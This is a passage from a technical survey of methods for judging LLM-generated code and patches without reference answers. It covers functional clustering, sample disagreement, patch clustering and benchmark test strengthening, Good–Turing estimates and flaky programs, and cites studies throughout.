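| 10% | 0.003% | almost never | almost never |
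| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If two programs differ on a fraction δ of inputs, testing about 3/δ random inputs gives a 95% chance of seeing the difference. Separating many programs takes more inputs, because there are more pairs to tell apart. Twenty different behaviours form 190 pairs, and if each pair differs on 1% of inputs, 300 inputs leave about nine pairs unseparated on average. A thousand inputs will usually separate them all.

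The formula assumes random inputs, but in functional clustering a language model writes them. These inputs can reveal differences more often than random ones, since a model may well include edge cases such as the empty list. They can also do so less often, because a model that omitted a case when writing the program may omit it again when writing the inputs. The formula also provides little assurance if someone has hidden a difference on purpose, because δ can then be tiny.

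### Results on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench

Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested functional clustering with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. On HumanEval, where they used only GPT-4o's programs, a single sample was correct 84.9% of the time. With a threshold meant to keep wrong answers to about 2%, the method gave a correct program for 85.2% of the tasks.

Four wrong programs passed that threshold, all because the model had misread the task. One task is to determine whether the length of an interval is a prime number, but the description doesn't define "length", which could mean the distance between the endpoints or the number of integers in the interval. After Ravuri and Amarasinghe clarified the four descriptions, the model solved all four tasks with high confidence. But they could identify those tasks only because HumanEval includes reference answers.

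LiveCodeBench is harder. Its results cover 212 tasks, after Ravuri and Amarasinghe removed seven that accept several outputs for the same input.

| How the program is chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 35.1% |
| Largest class, with an answer for every task | 50.9% |
| Largest class, threshold allowing about 2% wrong answers | 36.8% |
| Largest class, threshold with no wrong answers observed | 15.6% |
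| Perfect choice among the 100 samples | 68.9% |

Choosing answers with the 2% threshold solves slightly more tasks than choosing a sample at random, but a random sample is wrong on about 65% of tasks. The strict threshold accepts an answer only when one class has more than 57% of the samples. It accepted answers on 33 tasks (15.6%), and all were correct, but that is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also set this threshold after seeing which answers were wrong, so it could do worse on new tasks.

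They then read the programs for the tasks on which the largest class had failed. The number of tasks in each category follows from their results with that category left out:

| Cause of failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Program too slow for the time limit | 52 |
| Wrong algorithm | 17 |
| Overlooked constraint | 14 |
| Incomplete program, such as one that never prints its result | 12 |
| One-line mistake | 10 |

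Half of these failures are therefore slow programs, which comparing outputs cannot detect. Overlooked constraints reduce performance most at high confidence. Excluding the 14 tasks where they occur raises the share solved with no observed error from 15.6% to 27.3%, while excluding the 17 tasks with a wrong algorithm raises it only to 16.9%. Programs that ignore the same constraint tend to agree, so they form large classes.

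Ravuri and Amarasinghe conclude that clustering removes nearly all random errors and leaves those caused by the model misunderstanding the task. This helps identify what to improve, but a user who receives a wrong program is no better off if the cause was a misunderstanding rather than a random error.

### Disagreement proves an error

If two programs give different outputs on an input that has only one right output, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this fact to calculate a minimum error rate. They define two quantities for each task:

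- The error E is the chance that a random sample gives the wrong output on a random input.
- The incoherence I is the chance that two independently drawn samples give different outputs on a random input.

Whenever the two outputs differ, the first sample is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are. The chance of this is at most the sum of the two separate chances, each of which is E:

> I ≤ E + E, so E ≥ I / 2

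If two samples disagree on 10% of inputs, at least 5% of their outputs must be wrong. An evaluator can measure this disagreement rate without knowing any of the correct outputs.

The true error can be much higher than this minimum. The next table shows two extreme cases for one input, one where all the wrong samples give different outputs and one where they all give the same output.

| Samples that are wrong | Incoherence if wrong outputs all differ | Minimum error | Incoherence if wrong outputs are all the same | Minimum error |
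|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 9.5% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 99% | 49.5% | 18% | 9% |

When all the wrong samples agree, a model that is wrong 90% of the time has the same incoherence as one that is wrong 10% of the time. If every sample contains the same mistake, incoherence is zero.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten samples per task and 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' test inputs. On average, the samples disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where a model made errors. These are percentages of tasks, although the paper sometimes describes the result as detecting two thirds of incorrect programs. The method raises no false alarms if each input has only one correct output.

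Agreement among samples was much weaker evidence of correctness. On MBPP tasks where the samples never disagreed, 19% of outputs were still wrong, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval the figures were 5% and 10.5%.

Drawing more samples helped more than adding inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two samples per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised that share only from 68% to 74%. Rare differences between samples would have shown up with a hundred times as many inputs, so most of the missed errors are probably mistakes that the samples share.

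Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks on which each model's samples never disagreed, and compared this ranking with the one given by pass@1. The rank correlation was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 means identical rankings. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace reference answers for ranking models.

That conclusion seems too strong for comparing models of similar ability. The 16 models range from small open-weight ones to the best of mid-2025, so even a rough measure can put most of them in order. Incoherence also favours models whose samples behave alike. On HumanEval, it revealed 92% of the tasks with errors for Llama 3 8B, but only 30% for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Sonnet's average incoherence was less than a quarter of DeepSeek R1's, although its error was only slightly lower (6.1% against 7.2%). If newer models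 are more consistent, disagreement between samples will reveal even fewer of their errors.

### Asking a language model which programs match

Sometimes nobody can run the samples, for example because a database query needs private data. *Functional Entropy* instead uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each new sample would give the same outputs as a representative of every existing class on all valid inputs. If a class matches, the sample joins it. Otherwise, the sample starts a new class.

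The method then calculates the entropy of the classes, which measures how widely the samples are spread. If p(C) is the share of samples in class C, the entropy is

> H = −Σ p(C) × ln p(C)

Entropy is zero when all samples are in one class and highest when each sample is in its own class. Unlike the share of the largest class, it also depends on how the other samples are distributed. Suppose the largest class holds 60 of 100 samples. The entropy is 0.67 if the other 40 form a single class and 2.15 if they are all different. But a single second class of 40 may well mean that the description has two plausible readings, even though the lower entropy makes that task look safer.

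The paper measures how well such scores separate right programs from wrong ones by the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores would give 0.5. Entropy reached 0.83 to 0.86 on Python tasks, 0.67 to 0.84 on SQL queries and only 0.63 to 0.70 on Java tasks. On Python, counting how many of ten samples matched the answer did about as well.

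More than 93% of the judge's classes with several members were pure, meaning that all members gave the same results when executed. A pure class can still consist entirely of wrong programs. Purity also does not reveal when the judge separates equivalent programs. If it put ten equivalent programs into ten classes, no class would have a second member and purity would not fall. In a separate count, the judge made this error on 10% to 18% of Python samples and up to 45% of correct SQL queries. These figures are upper estimates, because programs that match on the available tests may differ elsewhere. Wrongly splitting a class makes the model look less certain than it is, so this error leads to caution more often than to false confidence.

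### When wrong programs agree

In *UCoder*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) state the assumption behind functional clustering as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". They use programs from the largest class to train the model that wrote them, and they prove that this class is very likely to be correct if there are enough tests. The proof assumes that two wrong programs give the same output on any one test with probability at most p, where p < 1. The chance that they match on all m tests is then at most p^m. For p = 0.8 and 100 tests, that is about two in ten billion.

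But two programs based on the same misreading will match on every test, so for them p is 1 and more tests don't help. The proof excludes this case. Still, the training improved the models on most benchmarks, so the largest classes must have been right often enough to be useful.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe found at least one correct program among the 100 samples for 146 of their 212 LiveCodeBench tasks, but the program from the largest class failed on 38 of those 146. Some of these programs failed only because they were too slow.

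Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, looked for large classes of wrong programs. They drew six programs per problem from each of two small models, using the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, and examined the problems on which at least three of the six were wrong. The largest class had five or six members on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and on 49% for Qwen3-8B, so a user who trusted a class that large would have accepted a wrong program.

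Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, describe a typical case. The task is to replace the question marks in a string with letters so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order, or to report that this is impossible. Given "ab??e" and "abcde", a program should return "abcde". In GPT-4o's most common mistake, the program does not move to the next letter of the second string when a letter already matches, so it reports that there is no solution. About 23% of GPT-4o's samples behave this way, and only 7% are correct.

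Tests written by a model may not reveal a shared mistake either. In another of Dai and colleagues' examples, a task requires at least as many black balls as white ones. The program always chose equal numbers, and the specification that the same model wrote to check it contained the same mistake, so the wrong program passed.

Human programmers make shared mistakes too. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program independently. As *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recounts, an experiment by Knight and Leveson found that such programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because different people read an ambiguous specification in the same way.

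### Drawing samples from more than one model

Wei and colleagues address this by mixing samples from different models, which they expect to make different mistakes. When they took three programs each from GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, the share of problems with five or more matching programs fell to 6%. A class of five must include at least two programs from each model, so a mistake that only one model makes can't produce a class that large.

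One method calculates the share of each model's samples in each behaviour class, averages these shares across two models, and calculates the entropy of the result. Suppose all of model A's samples fall into one wrong class and all of model B's into another. Each model alone has an entropy of zero and looks certain. Averaging gives each class a share of 50% and an entropy of 0.69 overall, which correctly indicates doubt.

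To see whether this helps a user decide which programs to accept, Wei and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the wrong programs got through, and measured how many correct ones did:

| Model | Correct programs accepted, one model | Correct programs accepted, two models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 41% | 60% |

The gain from mixing samples from two models depends on how different the models are. Entropy tracked correctness clearly better when the models came from different developers, only a little better for two Qwen models, and no better when gpt-oss-120B was paired with the smaller gpt-oss model. A drawback of mixing is that if only one of the two models can solve a task, the correct class can't hold more than half of the samples.

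Models from different developers can also share mistakes, since they learn from similar data. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen that calls this the "popularity trap", where several models that vote may settle on the same plausible but wrong program. Adding a second model reduces the risk of a large class of wrong programs, but an ambiguous description can mislead both models.

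### When right programs disagree

In the question-mark task, an input can have several correct answers. If the strings are "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are valid, so correct programs can end up in different classes.

This affects each method differently. Suppose 60% of samples are correct but use four equally common ways of filling the spare places. Each correct class then has 15% of the samples, so a wrong class with 20% would be the largest. Functional clustering with a high threshold would at least give no answer, but incoherence would indicate an error even if every sample were correct, because correct programs disagree with each other.

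Ravuri and Amarasinghe exclude such tasks, as do Wei and colleagues. This only partly solves the problem for an evaluator, because someone must first identify the tasks.

Dai and colleagues instead change the question. Their tool asks the model for two other kinds of program:

- An enumerator takes the two original strings and lists every valid answer.
- A reverse program takes the first string and a filled-in answer, and lists every second string for which that answer would be valid.

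The tool checks the enumerator and the reverse program against each other. If the enumerator lists "ab" as an answer for "??" and "a", the reverse program should list "a" for "??" and "ab". The two programs need different algorithms, so they are unlikely to contain matching mistakes. Once an enumerator passes this check, the tool uses it to test ordinary samples, whose output must be on the enumerator's list. Correct samples can return different valid answers, but correct enumerators agree because each input has only one complete list of valid answers.

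In the example, this picks out the correct program although only 7% of samples behave like it. Across all tasks, Dai and colleagues report 7% higher reliability than with the strongest alternative, which accepts a program only if at least half of the samples behave like it. An enumerator is practical only for small inputs, because even seven question marks allow eight billion fillings. The model also derives both new tasks from the original description, so if it misreads the description at that stage, the enumerator and the reverse program could both be wrong in the same way.

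### Turning a class size into an error rate

The share of samples in a class estimates how often the model writes a program with that behaviour on the chosen inputs. It isn't the probability that the program is right, and a small share doesn't mean the program is wrong, as the 7% class in the question-mark task shows.

Even a few known answers per task can narrow this gap. Contest problems come with some public example tests, which Wei and colleagues used in a system where two smaller models try each problem first and a larger model takes over if their programs look unreliable. When the system judged reliability by both the share of samples that passed the public tests and the agreement among those samples, 92% of the programs it accepted from the smaller models were correct. The figure was 74% with agreement alone and 68% with the public tests alone.

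An evaluator can also use a random check, like the one for skipped tests, to estimate the error rate among tasks with a class above the threshold. If there are 5,000 such tasks, checking 300 at random and finding no mistakes is enough to put an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. The result holds only for that model and that kind of task, so a new model needs a new check, especially if its samples agree more often than the old model's.

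## Auditing by reading one program from each group

A reviewer may have twenty patches for one bug that all pass every available test, so those tests can't sort them. If new tests sort the patches into six groups, the reviewer could read one patch from each group instead of all twenty. Those six reveal more about the other fourteen when the new tests are better at separating patches that behave differently.

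### Generating tests that separate patches

Martinez, Kechagia and colleagues (2022), in *Test-based Patch Clustering for Automatically-Generated Patches Assessment*, introduced xTestCluster, which sorts patches for Java bugs in this way. The patches may come from several repair tools. For each bug, xTestCluster does the following:

1. It applies each patch and has two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, write tests for the changed files. These tests record what the patched program does, whether or not that is right.
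2. It runs the tests several times and discards any with inconsistent results.
3. It runs every remaining test on every patch, including tests generated from other patches.
4. It puts patches in one class if they fail the same tests with the same error messages.
5. It shows the reviewer one patch from each class, along with the tests that separate the classes.

Suppose a function that averages a list crashes when the list is empty. The project's tests require 3 for [2, 4] and 0 for the empty list, and four patches pass both:

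| Patch | New return value | Result for [5] | Result for [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` | 5 | 1.5 |
| B | `sum(xs) / max(len(xs), 1)` | 5 | 1.5 |
| C | `sum(xs) / len(xs) if len(xs) > 1 else 0` | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | `sum(xs) // max(len(xs), 1)` | 5 | 1 |

A test generated from patch A expects 5 for [5], so C fails it. A test generated from C expects 0, so the other three fail it. Failing a generated test therefore isn't evidence that a patch is wrong. The failures only show that A and B behave alike and that C and D each behave differently.

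The reviewer now has three patches to read instead of four, and the two inputs that separate them. Anyone who knows that the average of [5] is 5 and the average of [1, 2] is 1.5 can reject C and D without reading their code.

### What xTestCluster saved and what it missed

Martinez and colleagues collected 1,910 patches from 25 repair tools. Earlier researchers had labelled 679 of them correct and 1,231 wrong. The team removed duplicates, patches that failed the existing tests and bugs with fewer than two usable patches, which left 139 bugs.

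xTestCluster found more than one class for 68 of these bugs. For those 68, the median fall in the number of patches to review was 50%. They had a median of eight patches each, so a typical reviewer would read about four. For 14 of the 68, every patch was in a class of its own, so grouping saved no reading.

For the other 71 bugs (51%), xTestCluster found no difference between the patches. They may have been equivalent, or the generated tests may have missed the difference. The labels help to tell these cases apart. The last column of this table follows from figures that Martinez and colleagues report for all 139 bugs and for the 68 that split:

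| Labels of the patches for a bug | Bugs | Several classes | One class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| All wrong | 42 | 26 | 16 |
| Some correct, some wrong | 65 | 39 | 26 |

Of the 65 bugs with both correct and wrong patches, 26 had all their patches in one class. Another 24 had more than one class, but at least one class still contained both kinds of patch. The classes fully separated correct patches from wrong ones for the remaining 15 bugs, or 23% of the 65. Martinez and colleagues report 38% because they count only the 39 bugs whose patches split into more than one class.

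A mixed class causes merging errors if an auditor applies one verdict to all its members. Someone who needs only one working patch can still safely use a correct representative, because they have read that patch.

Choosing the shortest patch as the representative didn't help much. In the 27 mixed classes, a random choice was correct about half the time. The shortest patch was certain to be correct in 13 of them, and in another eight, correct and wrong patches tied for shortest.

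Better tests would help more. Among the bugs with both correct and wrong patches, EvoSuite alone kept the two kinds in separate classes for 12 bugs, Randoop alone for 11, and the two together for 15. Each tool ran once per patch with a limit of one minute, so longer or repeated runs might separate more patches. For one bug with 17 patches, generating the tests takes about half an hour at most if each patch changes one file, and the reviewer then reads three patches instead of 17. One of that bug's three classes contained only correct patches, and the other two contained only wrong ones.

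### Patches that pass the same benchmark tests

SWE-bench Verified accepts a patch if it passes the test files that the developer changed when fixing the bug. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches from three coding agents. They first ran the rest of each project's tests, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They then used a new tool, PatchDiff, to look for differences between each patch and the developer's own:

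1. PatchDiff finds functions that run the changed code and that existing tests call directly. It selects up to ten of them, preferring those closest to the change.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. It asks the model to repair tests that fail with both patches.
4. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

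PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed all the project's tests. Two ordinary test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found no differences on 133 patches that met their technical requirements, while PatchDiff found differences for 56 of them. This was partly because Pynguin often crashed and CoverUp had trouble setting up the projects. Still, an auditor who used xTestCluster's method on a large Python project might find very few differences between the patches.

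One of the 260 patches was for the mathematics library SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The developer's patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but the agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both patches passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff distinguished them using a point with an imaginary coordinate, which only the developer's version rejected.

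A patch can differ from the developer's without being wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the bug reports didn't specify what should happen. One patch for the plotting library Matplotlib let users save a figure but left one of the figure's attributes empty after loading. The developer's patch kept that attribute available, but the bug report didn't specify whether this was required.

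If the sample of 77 is representative, about 11% of all accepted patches are certainly wrong. Counting every undecided patch as wrong would raise this to about 31%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, also stress that a person has to compare each difference with the requirements before calling it an error. The undecided patches are still useful because each one gives the auditor a specific question to ask whoever wrote the requirements.

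PatchDiff compares a program with the developer's patch, but an auditor without a reference could instead compare each sample with the representatives of the classes found so far.

### Strengthening the tests for a whole benchmark

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to add tests to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model first writes tests for the parts of the program that affect the changed code or depend on it, concentrating on lines that no test has reached. It then writes slightly altered versions of the developer's patch. If a wrong version passes all the tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If a version equivalent to the developer's patch fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

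Three models vote on whether each altered version is equivalent to the original. On a random sample of 100, their verdict agreed with a human's 98% of the time.

Yu and colleagues then tested 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%) across 251 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Strengthening the tests cost about $2.50 per task.

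Without the new tests, the accepted patches for a task form one class, with an average of 22 patches. An auditor who reads one of them can't safely judge the rest, because in the 251 affected tasks the class contained an average of almost nine patches that the new tests reject.

A Django task shows how many patches in a class can be wrong. The program has to pass a database password to another process as text, so the developer's patch first converts the password to a string. The original tests used only passwords that were already strings, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. If all 25 came from the 30 agents, at most five patches in the class could have been right. Agreement between the agents would not have exposed the mistake, since most of them made it.

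Added tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that required an incidental detail of the developer's patch. One test rejected any output longer than 42 characters, only because the developer had chosen that limit. They revised or removed such tests before calculating the results above. Wu and colleagues point out that 53 out of 500 is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches that the tests would wrongly reject.

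Overly strict tests do less harm in an audit than in a benchmark, where they fail correct patches. In an audit, such a test puts two correct patches in different classes, so the reviewer reads one extra patch.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, provide some guidance on which inputs to add. They also altered the developer's patches, and for 385 of the 500 tasks at least one altered version passed every original test. They examined 77 of these tasks and sorted the gaps in the tests into four kinds:

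| Gap in the tests | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests try too few inputs | 43 |
| The tests run only some of the changed paths | 15 |
| The tests check the result too loosely | 13 |
| The tests leave out a relevant environment or setting | 6 |

More than half of the altered versions that passed had a changed condition, so inputs on both sides of every condition in a patch are good ones to test first. To avoid overly strict tests, Li and colleagues rewrote each developer's patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and discarded any test that the rewritten patch failed. An auditor could do the same with one of the samples.

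Even so, generated tests rarely separate all the correct patches from the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues report the best result on *SWEPatchTest*, the collection of 82,579 patches. The generated tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the fixed one in 59% of tasks. But they accepted every patch labelled correct and rejected every patch labelled wrong in only 9% of tasks.

### Asking a model whether two patches are equivalent

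If running the patches is difficult, an auditor could have a language model compare them by reading the code, as in *Agentic Code Reasoning*. The structured prompt that made Claude Opus 4.5 trace every test also required a counterexample if the model judged two patches different. The next table compares this prompt with simpler settings:

| Comparison | How the model worked | Accuracy | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
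| 170 difficult pairs | Explored the code, ordinary prompt | 78.2% | 10 |
| 170 difficult pairs | Explored the code, structured prompt | 88.8% | 28 |
| 200 patches against a reference | Saw only the task and the patches | 86.0% | 1 |
| 200 patches against a reference | Also saw the changed files | 87.5% | 1 |
| 200 patches against a reference | Explored the code, ordinary prompt | 87.0% | 20 |
| 200 patches against a reference | Explored the code, structured prompt | 93.0% | 38 |

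Exploring the project hardly helped the model on the 200 patches until it also had to justify each claim. Its remaining errors came mainly from not tracing the code far enough, guessing what a library function does from its name, or noticing a difference but dismissing it as irrelevant.

For an auditor, wrongly judging two patches equivalent is a more serious error than wrongly judging them different, because nobody will then read the second patch, while the opposite error only adds some reading. On the difficult pairs, the model with the structured prompt missed 17% of the differences and wrongly flagged 7% of the equivalent pairs as different.

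Suppose 190 of 200 patches behave like the representative and ten don't. At those error rates, the model would flag about eight of the ten, along with 13 of the 190. The auditor would read about 22 patches instead of 200 but miss about two of the ten that behave differently. An auditor who can run the code can remove most of the false alarms by running the model's counterexamples, but has no such check when the model labels two patches equivalent.

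Errors also spread if the auditor links patches in chains. f1x can do this safely because every link is certain, but with a fallible judge, one mistaken link could merge two large classes. Comparing each patch only with each class's representative limits the effect of a mistake.

Equivalence here only means equal verdict vectors, so even a perfectly accurate judge would put the 25 faulty Django patches in the same class as the correct ones. An auditor who can run those tests gets the same classes without a model. For auditing, the model would have to look for differences that the tests miss, and the accuracy figures above don't measure that. The same caution applies to models that sort whole programs into classes, as in *Functional Entropy*.

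### Which classes to read first

Suppose an auditor has sorted 200 samples into 18 classes. Six classes have 90, 40, 25, 15, 10 and 8 members, and the other twelve have one member each.

An auditor who wants to estimate how often the model writes acceptable code should start with the largest classes. Reading one program from each of the six largest covers 188 of the samples, or 94%. The twelve remaining programs can change the estimate by at most six percentage points, so the auditor may decide not to read them.

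An auditor looking for rare and harmful behaviour should start with the smallest groups. If a model deletes a user's files in one program out of 200, that program will probably be in a group of its own, provided that the grouping inputs reveal the deletion. Finding one such program in 200 gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, because it is compatible with anything from about 0.01% to 2.8%, or between 130 and 27,500 programs in a million.

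Many small classes will be harmless. A program may be alone in its class because it formats a number or handles an invalid input differently from the others. The auditor can often tell this before reading any code, by looking at the input on which the program's behaviour differs from that of the largest class.

It is worth having more than one person read the representative of a large class, because a mistaken judgment about it affects every member. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Le and others in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. It is also worth reading several members of the class, since one could behave differently from the others on an untested input.

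### Estimating how much is still unseen

The number of single-member classes also helps the auditor decide whether to draw more samples. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of classes with exactly one member, then

> chance that the next sample opens a new class ≈ f₁ / n

With 12 single-member classes among 200 samples, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

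This works because the order of the samples doesn't matter if they are independent draws. When the 200 samples are shuffled, the last one opens a new class only if no other sample belongs to its class, which is true of 12 of the 200. The 201st sample should therefore open a new class with a probability of about 12/200.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that the estimate is slightly too high on average, because the 201st sample has one more predecessor than the 200th. A class with probability p adds p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ to the average estimate but only p(1 − p)²⁰⁰ to the true average. With 200 samples, the estimate is too high by at most 0.2 percentage points on average.

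Chance matters more. Twelve is a small count, so a reasonable range for the true figure is roughly 3% to 9%. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are much weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a limit on how far the unseen share can rise above its own average:

> P(unseen share ≥ average + ε) ≤ exp(−ε² × n)

With 200 samples, this only limits the chance of exceeding the average by 12 points to about 6%.

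Like the pass@k formula, the method assumes independent draws from one distribution, so the auditor has to keep the model, prompt and settings the same and can't ask the model for programs that differ from earlier ones. The auditor also has to count duplicates, because a class containing a program that appeared twice isn't a single-member class.

The auditor also needs a fixed rule for sorting samples, preferably with inputs chosen in advance. xTestCluster generates tests from the patches, so adding a patch could add tests that split existing classes. The estimate also depends on which rule the auditor chooses. If the auditor groups programs by exact text, almost every sample may be in its own class, and the estimate approaches 100%. If the auditor groups them by verdict and they all pass the same weak tests, there is one class and the estimate is zero, even if the programs behave differently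 on other inputs.

An estimate of zero does not mean that nothing remains to be found, because a fault too rare to appear among the samples does not affect the number of single-member classes. Other formulas are also limited. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that no method can bring the relative error to zero for every distribution, even with unlimited samples.

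An estimate of 6% means that another 50 samples should reveal at most about three new classes on average, and probably fewer, because each new class found lowers the chance that the next sample belongs to an unseen one. The auditor can weigh those classes against the work of drawing and sorting 50 more samples.

Not every new class will matter to the auditor. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses a version of the estimate that counts only interesting items. If three of the twelve single-member classes contain something worrying, the chance that the next sample shows a new worrying behaviour is about 3/200, or 1.5%. To count the worrying classes, the auditor has to read all twelve programs and apply the same definition of "worrying" to every class.

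With coding agents, five samples per task are too few to give a useful estimate for any one task, but an auditor can average over many tasks. If 500 tasks with five samples each produce 600 single-member classes, another sample of a randomly chosen task has a chance of roughly 600/2,500, or 24%, of behaving unlike the first five. The upward bias is larger with so few samples, up to about eight percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as 16% even before allowing for chance.

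## Programs that give different results on different runs

f1x applies the verdict from one run to a whole class, so a second run has to give the same verdict. Mechtaev and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their method. Suppose two patches differ only in a condition, `x > 0` in one and `x > 5` in the other, and the program draws x at random from 1 to 10. In a run that draws 7, both conditions are true, so f1x puts the patches in one class. Half of all runs would have separated them.

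Samples from a code model can vary in the same way. This function should return the most common word in a list, or the earliest one if there is a tie:

```python
def most_common(words):
    return max(set(words), key=words.count)
```

In ["tea", "milk", "tea", "milk"], both words occur twice, so the function returns whichever comes first in the set. The set's order depends on hash values, numbers that Python computes from the text and changes each time it starts. The function gives the right answer, "tea", in about half of all runs. But the order stays the same within one Python process, so an evaluator who calls the function ten times in a row sees the same output each time.

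Hash order is one of several common sources of variation:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | A program shuffles a list without fixing the seed, the number that determines the random sequence |
| Clock | A program calculates someone's age from today's date |
| Hash order | A program returns the first element of a set |
| Threads | Two threads update a counter at once, and one update is lost |
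| Network | A program downloads the current exchange rate |
| Time limits | A program takes between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, and the limit is one second |

The cause can also be in the test. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on a row order that the database doesn't guarantee.

Differences between runs of the same program are separate from the randomness in drawing samples. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent sessions on SWE-bench Verified and found that pass@1 from one session per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the session. Each session produces a new patch, so rerunning the tests on an old patch doesn't reduce that variation.

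### Copies of one program in different classes

Suppose two runs of the same program give the same output on any one test with probability 0.95, independently of the other tests. The chance that they agree on all 50 tests is

> 0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

Two exact copies of the program would therefore have the same output signature only about 8% of the time.

With 200 copies, the result depends on how the outputs vary. Suppose each test has two possible outputs and the usual one appears with probability q. Two runs agree on a test if both give the usual output or both give the other one. If they agree with probability 0.95, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.95 and q is about 0.974. A run then gives the usual output on all 50 tests with probability 0.974^50, or about 27%. The 200 copies would form one class of about 55 copies and more than 100 small classes.

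Functional clustering, with its 57% threshold, would give no answer here, even if the usual outputs were all correct. About 89 of the classes would have a single member, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new behaviour would be about 45%, even though there is only one program.

Grouping by verdict helps only when a program's different outputs get the same verdict. A correct program that fails each of 50 tests 1% of the time fails the suite in about 40% of runs.

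### A noisier score from a shared run

The opposite problem arises when one run decides the verdict for many programs. Take 50 programs that each pass a test with probability p = 0.9, and let the score be the share that pass. One program's verdict counts as 1 or 0 and has a variance of p(1 − p), or 0.09. If every program has its own independent run, the variance of the average is 50 times smaller:

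> standard deviation with separate runs = √(0.09 / 50) ≈ 0.042

If all 50 share one run, the score is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its variance is that of a single verdict:

> standard deviation with one shared run = √0.09 = 0.3

Both methods average 0.9, but the shared run scores zero one time in ten. Averaging r runs of the representative reduces the standard deviation to 0.3/√r. Reducing it to 0.042 takes 50 runs, as many as testing every program separately.

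Separate runs can also share some of their noise, for instance if they all take place while a package server is down. If any two of n verdicts have correlation ρ, the variance of the score is

> p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With 50 programs, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 0.042 to about 0.10. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports anecdotally that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, and recommends running evaluations at several times and on several days to average out such effects.

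### Equal distributions

For programs whose output varies between runs, equivalence has to mean that, for every input, two programs give each possible output with the same probability. Two correct programs for shuffling ten items will almost never produce the same order when each is run once, but both are equally likely to produce any of the 3.6 million possible orders.

A common mistake in shuffling is to go through the list and swap each item with one at a random position, including positions already dealt with. For three items, this gives 27 equally likely sequences of swaps, which can't divide evenly among the six possible orders. Three orders have a probability of 5/27 and the other three 4/27, instead of 1/6 each. An evaluator would need about 1,000 runs for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level.

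Equality of distributions is an equivalence relation, but a finite number of runs can't establish it. An evaluator can instead test for a difference. *Learning from the Test* (2026) does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It runs two agents five times each from the same starting state and reports a bug if the second scores significantly higher in a statistical test.

It is tempting to put two programs in one class whenever such a test finds no significant difference. But that relation isn't transitive, as three programs with 100 runs each can show:

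| Pair | Passes out of 100 | p-value | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 and 60 | 0.16 | no |
| B and C | 60 and 70 | 0.14 | no |
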